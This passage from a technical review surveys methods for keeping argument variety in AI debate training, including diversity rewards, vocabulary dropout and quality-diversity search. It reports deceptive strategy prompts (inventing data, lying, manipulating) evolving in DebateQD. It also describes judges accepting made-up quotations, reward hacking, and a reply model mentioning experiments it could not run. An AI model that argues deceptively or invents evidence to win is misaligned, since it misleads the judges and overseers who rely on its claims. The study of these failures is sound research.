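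where λ sets how much repetition costs. Suppose a critic has four objections to the steel bridge. A is that the deck sits below the flood mark, and B is that floating debris would hit the deck in a flood. C is the school road and D the lost monument. B resembles A at 0.9, C resembles A at 0.2, and D resembles both A and C at 0.1. B is no more like C than it is like A. With λ = 0.3, the selection goes as follows.

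| Objection | Strength | Score once A is in | Score once A and C are in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, flood mark | 0.80 | chosen | chosen |
| B, floating debris | 0.78 | 0.78 − 0.27 = 0.51 | 0.51 |
| C, school road | 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64 | chosen |
| D, monument | 0.55 | 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52 | 0.52 |

Choosing by strength alone would keep A, B and C, with a mean strength of 0.76. The rule keeps A, C and D, with a mean of 0.68, so keeping variety lowers the mean by about 0.08 in this set.

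D beats B by only 0.01, and the rule picks B instead if λ falls below 0.2875. When λ is between about 0.11 and 0.2875, the rule picks C before B but still ends with A, B and C. If the strengths come from only a hundred debates each, a selection this close is partly luck. D also causes most of the drop in mean strength. A critic that kept only A and C would have two different objections with a mean strength of 0.75.

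Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried a simpler version without strength scores. They drew ten answers to each question and kept five, choosing as many different answers as possible, before five agents debated. The share of questions where at least one of the five answers was correct rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

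The comparison group drew only five answers, while the method selects five from ten. The larger pool alone doesn't explain the rise, because five answers picked at random from ten include a correct one as often, on average, as five fresh draws. The rise therefore comes from the selection rule. The method still generates twice as many first answers, and a vote over all ten would better test whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

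Much less of the gain remained after the debate. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the varied start raised Qwen's accuracy after debate from 72.7% to 74.3%, while a majority vote scored 76.4%. On grade-school mathematics the varied start did better, reaching 92.0% compared with 84.7% for ordinary debate and 90.8% for the vote. The correct answer was often among those the agents proposed, but they did not always settle on it. Zhu and colleagues also found that debates with more varied first answers improved more, but the correlations were 0.07 and 0.02. Across more than 26,000 debates, these are statistically significant but account for less than 1% of the variation.

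### Keeping the disagreements

Variety at the start can still fade as the agents talk. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute as the study of lenses, selects again between rounds. A separate model reads all the answers, along with the current majority answer, and picks the agents who disagree most with each other and with the majority. The next round includes only those agents' messages, word for word. Each agent also sees how uncertain its peers were and what the majority answered.

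Their argument for doing so uses a formula for averaging. If N answers are equally reliable and any two have correlation ρ, their average is as informative as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, four agents are worth 1.6 and eight are worth 1.8, and no number of agents is worth more than 2. With ρ = 0.1, four are worth 3.1. The formula explains why copies of the same answer add little. It doesn't show that one should pick out the dissenters, who may be dissenting because they are wrong.

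With four agents, the method's average accuracy across six benchmarks was 2 to 10 points higher than ordinary debate's, depending on the model, and 1 to 6 points higher than a majority vote's. To test whether disagreement was responsible, the researchers had the filter keep similar answers instead. Accuracy was higher when the filter kept disagreements, by 6.7 points on arithmetic for both models tested and by about one point or less on formal logic. But for Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic, most of the improvement over ordinary debate did not depend on variety, since accuracy rose from 46.3% to 73.0% when the filter kept similar answers and to 79.7% when it kept disagreements.

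In these tasks, two different answers cannot both be right, so disagreement helps by exposing a mistake. But in a debate about a bridge, the flood, the school and the monument can all be good reasons to object. The accuracy gains are therefore weak evidence about whether a judge would find a less common objection convincing.

### Persuasiveness under diversity prompts

Few experiments have measured that directly. Hu and colleagues came closest by asking three people to rate essays on 30 topics for persuasiveness. Essays from the full method, with personas and debate, averaged 2.31. Essays that a single model planned and then wrote averaged 2.21, and essays it wrote without planning averaged 2.05. Raters put the full method first, sometimes in a tie, 51.7% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the planned essays and 41.4% for the unplanned ones.

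So the more varied method was at least as persuasive, although a gap of 0.10 on 30 topics is small. But the raters never saw essays from the version without personas, so the gain could come from planning by debate rather than from the personas. GPT-based scores on 64 topics do cover that version. Adding personas raised the preference score from 3.75 to 3.91 and slightly reduced the overlap between the points made in different essays, from 71.7 to 70.7. The essays with the highest preference score, 4.14, came from an earlier planning method and overlapped more, at 72.9.

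Verbalized Sampling also covers persuasion, in simulated conversations about giving money to charity. Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated donations and changes of mind with those of real people. They found that the method brought the donations much closer to the human pattern, but this comparison measures realism rather than how well anyone argued.

None of this replaces the missing experiment, which would compare a trained debater's win rates with and without a request for variety.

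### When variety costs strength

How much a varied set of objections lowers the critic's win rate depends on how the critic uses the set. If it draws one objection at random for each debate, its expected win rate is the mean for the set. A critic that draws from A, C and D wins 68% of its debates, while one that always raises the flood mark wins 80%, so the full loss from variety is 12 points, not 8. If the critic puts all three objections into one speech, their separate win rates aren't enough to predict the result, because a third objection may add support or may leave fewer words for the first two.

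Prompting for variety does make a critic worse when the weaker arguments lose for good reasons. If the monument objection wins 55% of the time with the training judge, with a second judge and with people who know the village, a critic that raises it more often is a worse critic. If strong arguments are those within five percentage points of the best, only A and B qualify, and they are nearly the same argument. A critic that raised only those two would have converged for good reason, and it would be a mistake to prompt it for variety.

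In other cases, the varied arguments score lower only because of the judge's taste. Suppose a second judge, who cares more about the village's history, gives the four objections 0.76, 0.73, 0.72 and 0.75. The first judge's top three then average 0.737 and the varied three average 0.743, so the varied set no longer scores lower. Typicality bias is one reason to expect such cases. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their own automatic judge may prefer well-formed conventional writing to more original writing.

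Variety can also improve the best argument found, even while it lowers the average. Suppose the critic can try three objections in separate debates and keep whichever wins. Suppose also that A, C and D fail independently, but B fails whenever A fails. Then A, B and C give the critic a 94% chance of at least one win (1 − 0.20 × 0.30), while A, C and D give it 97% (1 − 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.45), despite being weaker on average. The second set does better because its failures coincide less often, but choosing objections on different topics doesn't guarantee this. If B also failed independently, A, B and C would reach 99%.

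Zhu and colleagues measured this benefit when more of their debates began with a correct answer. Their results on MMLU show its limit, which is that someone still has to recognise the best candidate. A judge that misses the strength of the flood objection among near-copies will probably miss it in a varied list too.

Keeping only the winning argument is also best-of-n selection, so a frozen judge that prefers the flood mark will pick it from every varied list of arguments about that bridge. Trying varied arguments and rewarding only the best one helps a debater find strong arguments, but it doesn't reward the debater for keeping more than one.

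## Rewarding variety during training

When a debater keeps winning with one argument, rewarding only wins does nothing to preserve the others. Researchers have therefore tried adding reward terms that favor variety or penalize repetition, and one group blocks some words during training. Their experiments involve persuasion, replies to peer reviewers, stories and mathematics problems. None trained debaters to win before a separate judge, so the results are indirect evidence about debate training.

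### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus pays the model for spreading its probability over many outputs. If H(π) is the entropy and η sets the size of the bonus, training with both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + η H(π)

and the best shares are

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a)^(β/(β + η)) exp(r(a)/(β + η))

The entropy bonus divides differences in win rate by a larger number, so they matter less. It also raises the starting shares to a power below 1, which brings them closer together. With β and η both at 0.05, the school, flood and monument objections get shares of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25, compared with 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17 under the KL penalty alone. If all three won equally often, their shares would move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, so the bonus can raise the share of a neglected argument, which the KL penalty cannot do.

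The right value of η depends on the gaps between win rates, which nobody knows in advance. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy subject to a minimum level of quality. If the minimum is an average win rate of 0.65, the bridge critic can use each objection a third of the time. If it is 0.68, the most varied mix allowed uses the three objections 8%, 68% and 24% of the time. Raising the minimum by three wins in a hundred therefore lowers the effective number of objections from 3 to 2.2, and the school objection's share falls the most. In the reported experiments, the method produced more diverse outputs than ordinary training on human preferences did, at competitive quality.

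Neither version distinguishes a new argument from a new wording. Suppose the flood objection has a thousand equally good phrasings and the monument objection has ten. Entropy counts every phrasing as a separate output. With equal win rates and no KL penalty, the bonus would make the flood objection a hundred times as common as the monument objection.

### Penalties for repeated wording

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) trained small persuaders with 3 billion parameters. Each persuader argues with a larger model that begins by opposing a claim. Both models take three turns, and the persuader's reward depends on how far its opponent's agreement shifts.

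The persuader tended to repeat its earlier turns, although its prompt told it not to repeat or paraphrase them. Han and colleagues measured τ, the overlap between a speech and the persuader's earlier speeches in runs of eight tokens, and penalised any overlap above 10%:

r_repeat = min(0, 0.1 − τ)

They multiplied this term by 0.1 before adding it to a persuasion reward that ranges from −1 to 1. A speech that copied an earlier one completely would lose 0.09. A speech with 12% overlap, the highest level they report for ordinary reinforcement learning, would lose 0.002. If an opponent's agreement starts at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, moving its opinion of the claim one step on the five-point scale would earn about 0.17, more than eighty times the 0.002 penalty.

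Overlap still rose late in training with ordinary reinforcement learning. It stayed low when the persuader also received three objections the opponent might have, generated by the persuader's own base model. The full method adds a small classifier that estimates how much the opponent agrees with each objection.

| Training of the Qwen persuader | Average shift in agreement, in percentage points | Repetition late in training |
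|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | not applicable |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.7 | rose |
| With predicted objections | 11.9 | stayed low |
| With objections and estimated agreement | 19.2 | stayed low |

These averages cover three sets of topics, with the same opponent model as in training. The version with predicted objections alone repeated itself less but was less persuasive than the ordinary persuader, so reducing repetition wasn't enough to improve persuasion. The persuader apparently also needed information about which objections mattered to its opponent. In ten-turn conversations, the ordinary persuader's gains levelled off and then declined, while the full method's gains kept growing.

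Tests against another opponent, Phi-4, suggest that ordinary training had fitted the persuader to the opponent it trained against. The untrained Qwen persuader shifted Phi-4's agreement by 21.5 points on average, the one with ordinary training by 16.2, and the one trained with the full method by 22.0. A persuader based on Llama did not show this loss, so the effect may depend on the model.

The penalty applies only within one conversation. A persuader could use the same three arguments in every conversation about the bridge without being penalized, as long as it didn't repeat them within one. It could also avoid the penalty by changing every eighth word, which leaves no run of eight words intact. R-Zero's word-overlap penalty, which R-Diverse replaced, had similar gaps.

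### Bonuses for distance from stock answers

Another kind of bonus rewards a response for being unlike a set of typical ones. A simple version is

bonus = λ × (1 − highest similarity to any stock answer)

where λ sets its size. He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, used a variant to train RebuttalAgent, a model that writes authors' replies to peer reviewers. They found that rewards for format and quality alone could lead to templated replies, so they added a reward for diversity:

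R = 0.1 R_format + 0.3 R_think + 0.3 R_resp + 0.3 R_div

R_think scores the model's analysis and strategy, and R_resp scores the reply. R_div comes from a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, which scores each reply from 1 to 10 by how far it departs from templated writing. The scoring prompt covers style and structure and explicitly excludes technical correctness, so R_div concerns tactics more than arguments. The rest of the setup did little to protect variety, since the KL coefficient was 0.001 and there was no entropy bonus.

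The evidence that R_div helped is a single pair of replies to a reviewer, who asks whether an algorithm must restart when someone introduces evidence variables (variables whose values are already known). The model trained without R_div thanks the reviewer, lists four numbered changes to the paper and ends with a stock assurance. The final model answers in ordinary paragraphs.

The two replies also contradict each other, as the templated one says that the algorithm must restart and the more natural one says that it need not. A score for style does not reward correctness. He and colleagues removed each of the other three rewards in turn and measured the effect on quality, but report no such measurement for R_div.

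A model can also replace one template with another. Two published replies from the final model both begin by thanking the reviewer for an important question and end by thanking them again. One also mentions additional experiments, which the model had no means of running. Two selected examples can't establish how common either habit is, but a fixed set of stock answers doesn't protect against new ones.

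*Creative Priming* (2026) includes a comparison method that addresses this weakness. For each prompt, it samples stock answers from a frozen reference model and computes

reward = quality × diversity × deviation

Diversity measures how much a response differs from the others in its group, and the optional deviation term measures how much it differs from the reference model's answers. If every response moves to the same new template, the diversity term falls. The deviation term has a drawback in debate, because the reference model's usual argument may also be its best. If the flood objection was the standard one, a critic would get almost no reward for raising it, even though it wins.

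### Adding, multiplying or setting a threshold

Suppose a critic writes three critiques of the same bridge plan. A judge's votes give each critique a quality score from 0 to 1, and another score measures its novelty. A gate is a rule that gives the novelty bonus only when the quality score reaches a threshold, here 0.5.

| Critique | Quality | Novelty | Added | Multiplied | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
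| Strong and common | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| Weak and novel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Strong and novel | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 1.3 |

All three rules rank the strong novel critique first. The gate ranks the weak novel critique last, while adding and multiplying both rank it above the strong common one.

The ranking matters because many training algorithms compare each reward with the group's average. Adding the scores gives an average of 1.13, so training would make the weak novel critique more likely and the strong common one less likely. Multiplying them gives an average of 0.26 and has the same effect. The gate gives an average of 0.83, so both strong critiques would become more likely.

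Rescaling the novelty score can also correct the order. If novelty has a weight below 0.625, addition ranks the strong common critique above the weak one. Multiplying quality by 1 + novelty also gives the desired order, with scores of 0.88, 0.57 and 1.12. A gate needs less of this adjustment, but someone has to choose its threshold.

An argument also becomes less novel as the model learns to use it more often. The novelty of an argument type a can be defined as 1 − π(a), the chance that another speech on the same question uses a different type. Without a KL penalty, training settles when all the types still in use earn the same reward. For the three bridge objections, which win at rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65, multiplying win rate by novelty leads to shares of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Any further objection with a win rate below 0.43 would drop out, so multiplication can work well when several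 strong arguments exist.

Multiplication works less well when convergence is justified. Suppose that the flood objection wins 70% of its debates and the only alternative wins 20%. Under multiplication, the critic ends up using the weak objection in 22% of debates, compared with 25% under simple addition. A gate at 0.5 gives no bonus for the weak objection, so the critic converges on the flood objection. In the example with three strong objections, the gate gives almost the same mix as multiplication.

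### Quality-aware training in practice

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a method that multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity score. The researchers chose multiplication because the two scores have different scales, so one could dominate a sum. A trained classifier decides whether two responses to the same prompt mean the same thing. A response's diversity score is the fraction of the other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. For example, if two jokes in a group of four about programming play on the double meaning of "bug", each of them differs from two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3. The remaining two jokes differ from all the others and score 1.

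| Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in % | Average number of distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| Rewarded for quality only | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 43.5 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them and won more often. Li and colleagues attribute the higher quality to wider exploration during training. The pattern also held in a 70-billion-parameter model. The diversity figures warrant some caution because the classifier used in training learned from the same human-labelled data as the benchmark's classifier. For the win rates, GPT-4o compared general answers, with no opponent to rebut them.

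*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how preference training pairs responses. The method samples many responses to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then trains the language model to prefer the most unusual of the high-scoring responses over the least unusual of the low-scoring ones, whereas ordinary preference training would pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. A setting, ρ, determines how much of the score range counts as high or low.

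For the three bridge critiques, quality ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. With ρ at 30%, the upper group starts at 0.65 and contains both strong critiques. The method contrasts the strong novel critique with the weak one. The strong common critique isn't in this pair, so the method doesn't directly train the model against it. Because the threshold is relative, though, some responses always count as good, even when all of them are poor.

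Lanchantin and colleagues tested the method by having the model list five words for a story with a given title, a task where variety is easy to count. With ρ at 30%, the responses contained 74.6% more distinct words than after ordinary preference training, and quality was 6.4% lower. In another task, the model invented people with a name, a city and an occupation. After ordinary online training, which keeps sampling from the model as it changes, an average of only 8.5% of these details were unique. With the new method, 54.1% were unique, at about the same quality. Both tasks have many acceptable answers, whereas a debate question may have only a few strong arguments.

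Newer methods often add a diversity reward only to responses above a quality threshold, as *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) does. Responses below the threshold still earn their quality score, so the model can learn to improve them. Few stories pass early in training, so the model learns mainly about quality, and diversity starts to matter later.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each prompt and adds penalties for reward hacking, because irrelevant, malformed or wordy text can look diverse. It measures a response's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group instead of its average distance from all the others. Suppose a critic writes four identical critiques about the flood and four identical ones about the school. Every critique would earn some credit under average distance because it differs from half the group, but none would under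 nearest-neighbour distance because each has an exact copy.

That is a strict rule for debate, where a critic may be right to use a strong objection more than once. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt might also reward critics for varying weak objections. When a solution is correct, a critic may have only quibbles that win one vote in eight. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would not reward the critic for varying them, but a threshold adjusted to that problem might.

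*DIVE* (2025), a method for models that learn from their own solutions, removes extreme outliers before choosing a varied set. This can exclude broken or irrelevant responses, but it may also exclude correct arguments that are unusual.

### Judge errors and paraphrases

A gate works only as well as the quality score it uses. A judge that knows little about rivers may give the flood objection 0.4, which is too low for a novelty bonus. If the same judge gives an invented quotation 0.7, the critic gets a bonus for it, and a larger one if it invents a different quotation each time. Such a gate would protect the critic's variety but encourage more kinds of judge hacking. This risk is realistic, since Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge accepted made-up quotations.

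Noise in the judge's votes also weakens the gate. A critique with a 30% chance of winning each of eight independent votes will win at least four of them, and so receive the bonus, 19% of the time. More votes would make such errors rarer but wouldn't correct a bias that all the votes share.

The novelty score can fail even when the judge is right. "The deck lies below the flood mark" and "High water would cover the roadway" make the same objection in almost entirely different words. A score based on word overlap would treat the second as new, and one based on embeddings might give it some credit for novelty. The critic could then earn the bonus repeatedly by rewording one strong argument.

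DARLING's classifier is meant to prevent this by comparing meanings. But it was trained on general responses, and debate requires a narrower judgment about whether two objections rest on the same reason. A model trained against the classifier can also learn which paraphrases the classifier wrongly labels as new ideas. Researchers would need to check such a classifier's labels against people's judgments of argument types before debate training and again during it.

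### Blocking words at random

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, restrict what a model can write instead of changing its reward. They applied the restriction to the Challenger in R-Zero, which writes the Solver's mathematics problems. For each batch of problems, every token in the Challenger's vocabulary remains available with probability α, except for a protected set that the format requires and that is always available. If ℓᵥ is the model's raw score for token v, the score becomes

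ℓ̃ᵥ = ℓᵥ if v is available, and −∞ if v is blocked

A blocked token has a probability of zero, so even a large reward cannot bring it back in that batch. With α at 0.75, a stock phrase of 20 different unprotected tokens remains fully available in only 0.3% of batches. Each batch uses a new random selection, so the Challenger can't settle on one set of substitutes. The restriction applies both when the Challenger trains and when it writes problems for the Solver.

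| Solver's average on six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Self-play without dropout | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| KL-Cov | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| Vocabulary dropout, α = 0.85 | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Vocabulary dropout, α = 0.75 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

KL-Cov and Clip-Cov are meant to slow the loss of entropy by restricting updates on the tokens most responsible for it. They improved the larger Solver, but the problems stayed within 2% of the baseline on four measures of their makeup. Vocabulary dropout made the problems longer and gave them more distinct numbers. The size of the gain at 8 billion parameters is uncertain because some benchmarks have few questions. On one, the score without dropout was 40.8 with a standard error of 7.7. The smaller model did worse with the stronger restriction, probably because it had fewer ways to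 work around missing words.

Without dropout, most of the stagnation occurred between the first and second rounds. The larger Solver's average score on the Challenger's problems rose from 0.71 to 0.92, above the intended maximum of 0.7, so most problems were too easy. The Vendi score, policy entropy and an estimate of how much a model could learn from the problems also stopped changing. Self-BLEU and the share of problems unlike any from earlier rounds stayed flat throughout, so neither would have helped detect the stagnation. Self-BLEU was still useful for comparing methods, since dropout roughly halved it.

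Random restrictions could also create variety by producing nonsense. Dropout during problem writing lowered the correctness of the Challenger's answers by about 7%, so Dineen and colleagues compared only the problems whose answers another model had confirmed. In the smaller model, each method had about 270 of these, and the Vendi score was still 7.1 higher with dropout. They also trained a fresh model on verified problems from the 8-billion-parameter runs. It averaged 41.3 on seven benchmarks with the dropout problems and 38.2 with the baseline problems, so the problems themselves seem to have helped.

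Dropout doesn't always help. It lowered the average by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter Challenger wrote for a 4-billion-parameter Solver. It also didn't consistently help models already trained to follow instructions, which is the kind debaters usually start from.

In debate, random blocking would probably work best against fixed wording, such as the phrase "single, outcome-changing error" that Kenton and colleagues' critic repeated. A critic that couldn't use the word "flood" might argue about the school road instead, but it might just write "high water". Blocking words could also prevent debaters from quoting accurately, which is a problem when the judge sees only what they quote from a hidden story, as in the experiments of Arnesen and colleagues.

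## Keeping many strategies and opponents in play

Even with a reward for variety, a strong argument can push out a weaker one if the judge's preference for it outweighs the reward. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best candidates in each of several categories, so a flood objection competes only with other flood objections. Another approach lets all arguments compete but varies the opponents, in the hope that no single argument beats all of them.

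### Competition within families

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* applies quality-diversity search to debaters' instructions. Its method, DebateQD, has a Qwen 2.5 model debate under many different strategy prompts and searches for the prompts that win. The model's weights don't change, so this is evidence from debate without training.

The search starts with 35 prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. One rationality prompt tells the debater to use statistics, one authority prompt tells it that it is God, and one emotional prompt tells it that its father died yesterday. Each generation then goes through these steps:

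1. The prompts compete in debates about short stories that the judge cannot read. A match between two prompts consists of four debates, so that each prompt defends both the right and the wrong answer, and speaks both first and second.
2. A tournament pairs each prompt with the closest-ranked opponent it hasn't yet met. With 35 prompts, six rounds take about 100 matches, while playing every possible pairing would take 595.
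3. The results give each prompt an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess.
4. The search removes the weaker half of each family.
5. A language model reads the surviving prompts in a family and writes new ones of up to 200 words in the same style.

If two prompts have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected win rate of the first is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time. For the inept family, the search is reversed and removes the strongest prompts, to check that the ratings can detect bad debating.

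Prompts from different families debate each other, but they compete for survival only within their own family. If all 35 prompts competed for the same places, a family that started badly could disappear before rewriting could improve it.

In *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, a thesis on the same project, Reedi says DebateQD builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by their measured features and keeps the best one in each cell. DebateQD instead assigns each new prompt to the same family as the prompts that inspired it, and instructs the rewriting model to stay within that family.

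### Evolution compared with static generation

After 20 generations, the researchers compared DebateQD with static generation, in which a model received three sample prompts from each family and wrote 385 new ones, as many as the full search would produce. The model was not told which prompts won, and its own prompts were never used as examples for later ones.

| | Static generation | DebateQD |
|---|---|---|
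| Mean Elo, without the inept family | 412 | 544 |
| Mean embedding distance between prompts | 0.296 | 0.366 |

If both sets of ratings came from the same pool of debates, the 132-point gap means a typical evolved prompt would beat a typical static one about 68% of the time. The evolved prompts also differed more from one another in meaning, so the search improved strength without an evident loss of variety.

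The comparison doesn't show that the families caused the gains, which could come from evolution alone. Static generation used all seven families too, but it didn't select winners or rewrite them. To isolate the effect of the families, researchers would need to run another search with the same tournaments and rewriting, but with all the prompts competing for the same places.

The distance measure is also insensitive to variety within a family. In a set of 35 prompts with five per family, only 12% of pairs come from the same family. Suppose prompts from different families are 0.40 apart and prompts within a family are 0.30 apart. If every family then shrinks to near copies 0.05 apart, the overall mean falls only from 0.39 to 0.36. Prompt length may also affect the measure. In one run, rationality prompts grew from around ten words to more than 200, and a collection that mixes short early prompts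 with long late ones could look varied because of the difference in length.

The researchers measured the variety of the prompts but not of the speeches. They instructed debaters not to reveal their roles and limited each speech to 150 words. A debater playing a character who thinks they are God and one playing a character grieving for their father might quote the same sentence from a story to make the same point.

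The families are also groups of tactics, so preserving them doesn't preserve different types of argument. An emotional speech and a statistical one could both be about the school road. Families of tactics can be used for any question, but families of arguments would have to be built separately for each one, because a debate about a bridge and a debate about a short story have different arguments.

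### What happened inside the deception family

Examples from the deception family show how variety can shrink within a category. The five starting prompts instructed debaters to exaggerate their qualifications, claim that everyone agreed with them, invent data, lie or manipulate. By the twentieth generation, all five prompts shown instructed the debater to present itself as a leading authority, and most also instructed it to emphasise a consensus. The authority and social proof families were supposed to cover these tactics, so the deception family had come to overlap with them.

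One of the original prompts, "You try to manipulate", lasted until at least the fifteenth generation. Its rating was then 628, only 17 points below the best in the group, so the best prompt would be expected to beat it about 52% of the time. It is missing from the five prompts shown for the twentieth generation. The search may have dropped a tactic about as strong as the ones it kept, though the gap is so small that noise in the ratings could have been the cause. Smaller families, or a check that new prompts differ from the survivors, might have kept it.

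The separation protected honest tactics in one run with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions. Rationality had the highest ratings for much of the run, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. According to Reedi, the ratings had levelled off by then, so the change in ranking may not mean much. But if deception really had become stronger, a search without families would have started replacing rational prompts with deceptive ones, whereas DebateQD kept both.

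That protection applies only during the search. For their final tests, the researchers took the 15 highest-rated prompts, regardless of family. A system that keeps seven families during the search but then uses only the highest-rated prompts overall can still end up with one or two tactics.

Some families may also not deserve protection. The search keeps deceptive prompts throughout its run, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* warns that optimising for persuasion alone can encourage deception. The same paper reports a reassuring correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions. But the figure comes from a run with only ten questions and includes the inept family, whose deliberately bad prompts probably strengthen the correlation.

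### Using families to train weights

Debate training could use the same principle by comparing each speech only with others of its type. Suppose a critic writes three speeches about the school road, with win rates of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and three about the flood, with win rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Ordinary training compares each speech with the overall average of 0.65, so it would discourage two of the school speeches and encourage two of the flood speeches. The critic would then raise the flood more often.

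If training instead compared each speech with the average for its own type, it would encourage the best school speech and the best flood speech equally. The critic would get better at both objections without shifting from one to the other. Someone would still have to label the types and decide how often the critic should use each. The method would also preserve weak objections, so it would need a minimum win rate like the gate used with novelty bonuses.

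### Training against past opponents

Quality-diversity search keeps a strategy because it belongs to a category, whereas training against varied opponents keeps it only if it helps to win. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that self-play seeks the most robust solutions rather than every way to beat a given opponent. It also describes Digital Red Queen, a system that combines the two ideas. In this system, language models write small programs that compete to survive inside a virtual machine. Each new program faces all the earlier winners, and MAP-Elites keeps the candidates varied in each generation.

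The simplest way to vary opponents is to train against past checkpoints as well as the current model. Suppose the current proposer has learned to put every bridge deck above the flood mark. The flood objection now wins only 10% of the time, so a critic that faces only this proposer will stop using it. If half the critic's opponents are older proposers that still put decks below the flood mark, the objection is worth keeping, because it wins 70% of debates about those low decks. The school objection wins 60% at any deck height. A critic that reads each plan and chooses the better objection wins 65% overall, compared with 60% if it always uses the school objection and 40% if it always uses the flood objection.

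Past opponents can therefore help with the problem Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters lose the ability to expose errors that their opponents have stopped making. Past opponents don't help if one argument is slightly better against everyone. If the flood objection wins 70% of debates against every proposer and the monument objection wins 65%, training pushes the critic to drop the monument objection just as strongly, however many proposers it faces.

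Training against past opponents also dampens the cycles that can occur when calculations beat surveys, surveys beat attacks on sources, and attacks beat calculations. Suppose that, of ten past checkpoints, four always open with a calculation, three (including the latest) with a survey, and three with an attack.

| Opening speech | Win rate against the latest checkpoint | Win rate against all ten |
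|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Survey | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Attack on sources | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The best and worst speeches have win rates 20 percentage points apart against the latest checkpoint. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, that gap would multiply the ratio of their shares by about 55. The largest gap against all ten checkpoints is two points, which would multiply the ratio by only about 1.5.

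In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of what the opponent has done so far. Fictitious self-play applies this to learning programs by training an approximate best reply. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all a player's past strategies approaches an equilibrium, but the latest strategy need not. The newest debater may therefore open every speech the same way, even if the checkpoints as a whole are well balanced. To get the variety, developers have to use several checkpoints or train another model to imitate their average.

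*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pool of opponents used to train a racing agent. The agent faced a past checkpoint of itself 75% of the time. Training saved a checkpoint every 100 iterations, about 55 in total, and favoured recent ones but could still select old ones. The remaining opponents came from a fixed group of 20. Four of these tried to drive fast and ignored other racers, and sixteen came from different stages of separate training runs. The fixed group was included because, according to the paper, opponents from self-play alone tend to behave alike.

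Using past checkpoints in debate training would mostly require storage and the computing power to run them, since the older models wouldn't need more training. An older proposer would write some of the solutions that the critic attacks, and older critics would attack some of the new proposer's solutions. It's less clear how much this would help. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling between nearby checkpoints, but their critic often conceded early in training and seldom did later, so an early critic would at least give the proposer a different kind of opponent.

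### Leagues and response oracles

A league adds opponents with different training goals. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the game StarCraft II in 2019, made this approach well known. Its league included main agents, which had to do well against all opponents, and exploiters. Some exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, so they could find a weakness without being good players in general.

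In debate, an exploiter might be a critic trained only against the current proposer. If the proposer always ignores floods, the exploiter can specialise in arguments about them, and the proposer then has to learn about floods. But an exploiter can win with any argument the judge accepts, so if the judge accepts invented quotations, a league could produce several exploiters that specialise in them. The league would therefore need a second judge, or reference answers where they exist, to decide which exploiters to admit.

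Leagues also take much more computation because they train several debaters. Kenton and colleagues note that using separate weights for even one proposer and one critic would have doubled the memory needed.

Policy-space response oracles, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, choose the opponents more systematically. The method keeps a set of trained strategies and estimates how often each beats the others. It uses these win rates to calculate a mix of strategies that no strategy in the set can exploit. A new training run, called the oracle, then looks for the best response to that mix, and the resulting strategy is added to the set.

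For example, suppose the set contains only a debater that opens with calculations. The best response is to attack its sources, which wins 60% of the time. The attacker does better against either of these two strategies, so the mix consists entirely of attacks. The next training run produces a debater that uses surveys, which beats the attacker. With all three in the set, the mix becomes one third of each. No new response wins more than half its debates against this mix, so the process stops.

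A debate version would need many judged debates to fill in the table. Ten proposers and ten critics make 100 pairs, and adding one of each creates 21 more. At 100 debates per pair, the new pairs alone require 2,100 debates, and each win rate still has a standard error of about five percentage points. Errors of that size could change which strategies the mix includes.

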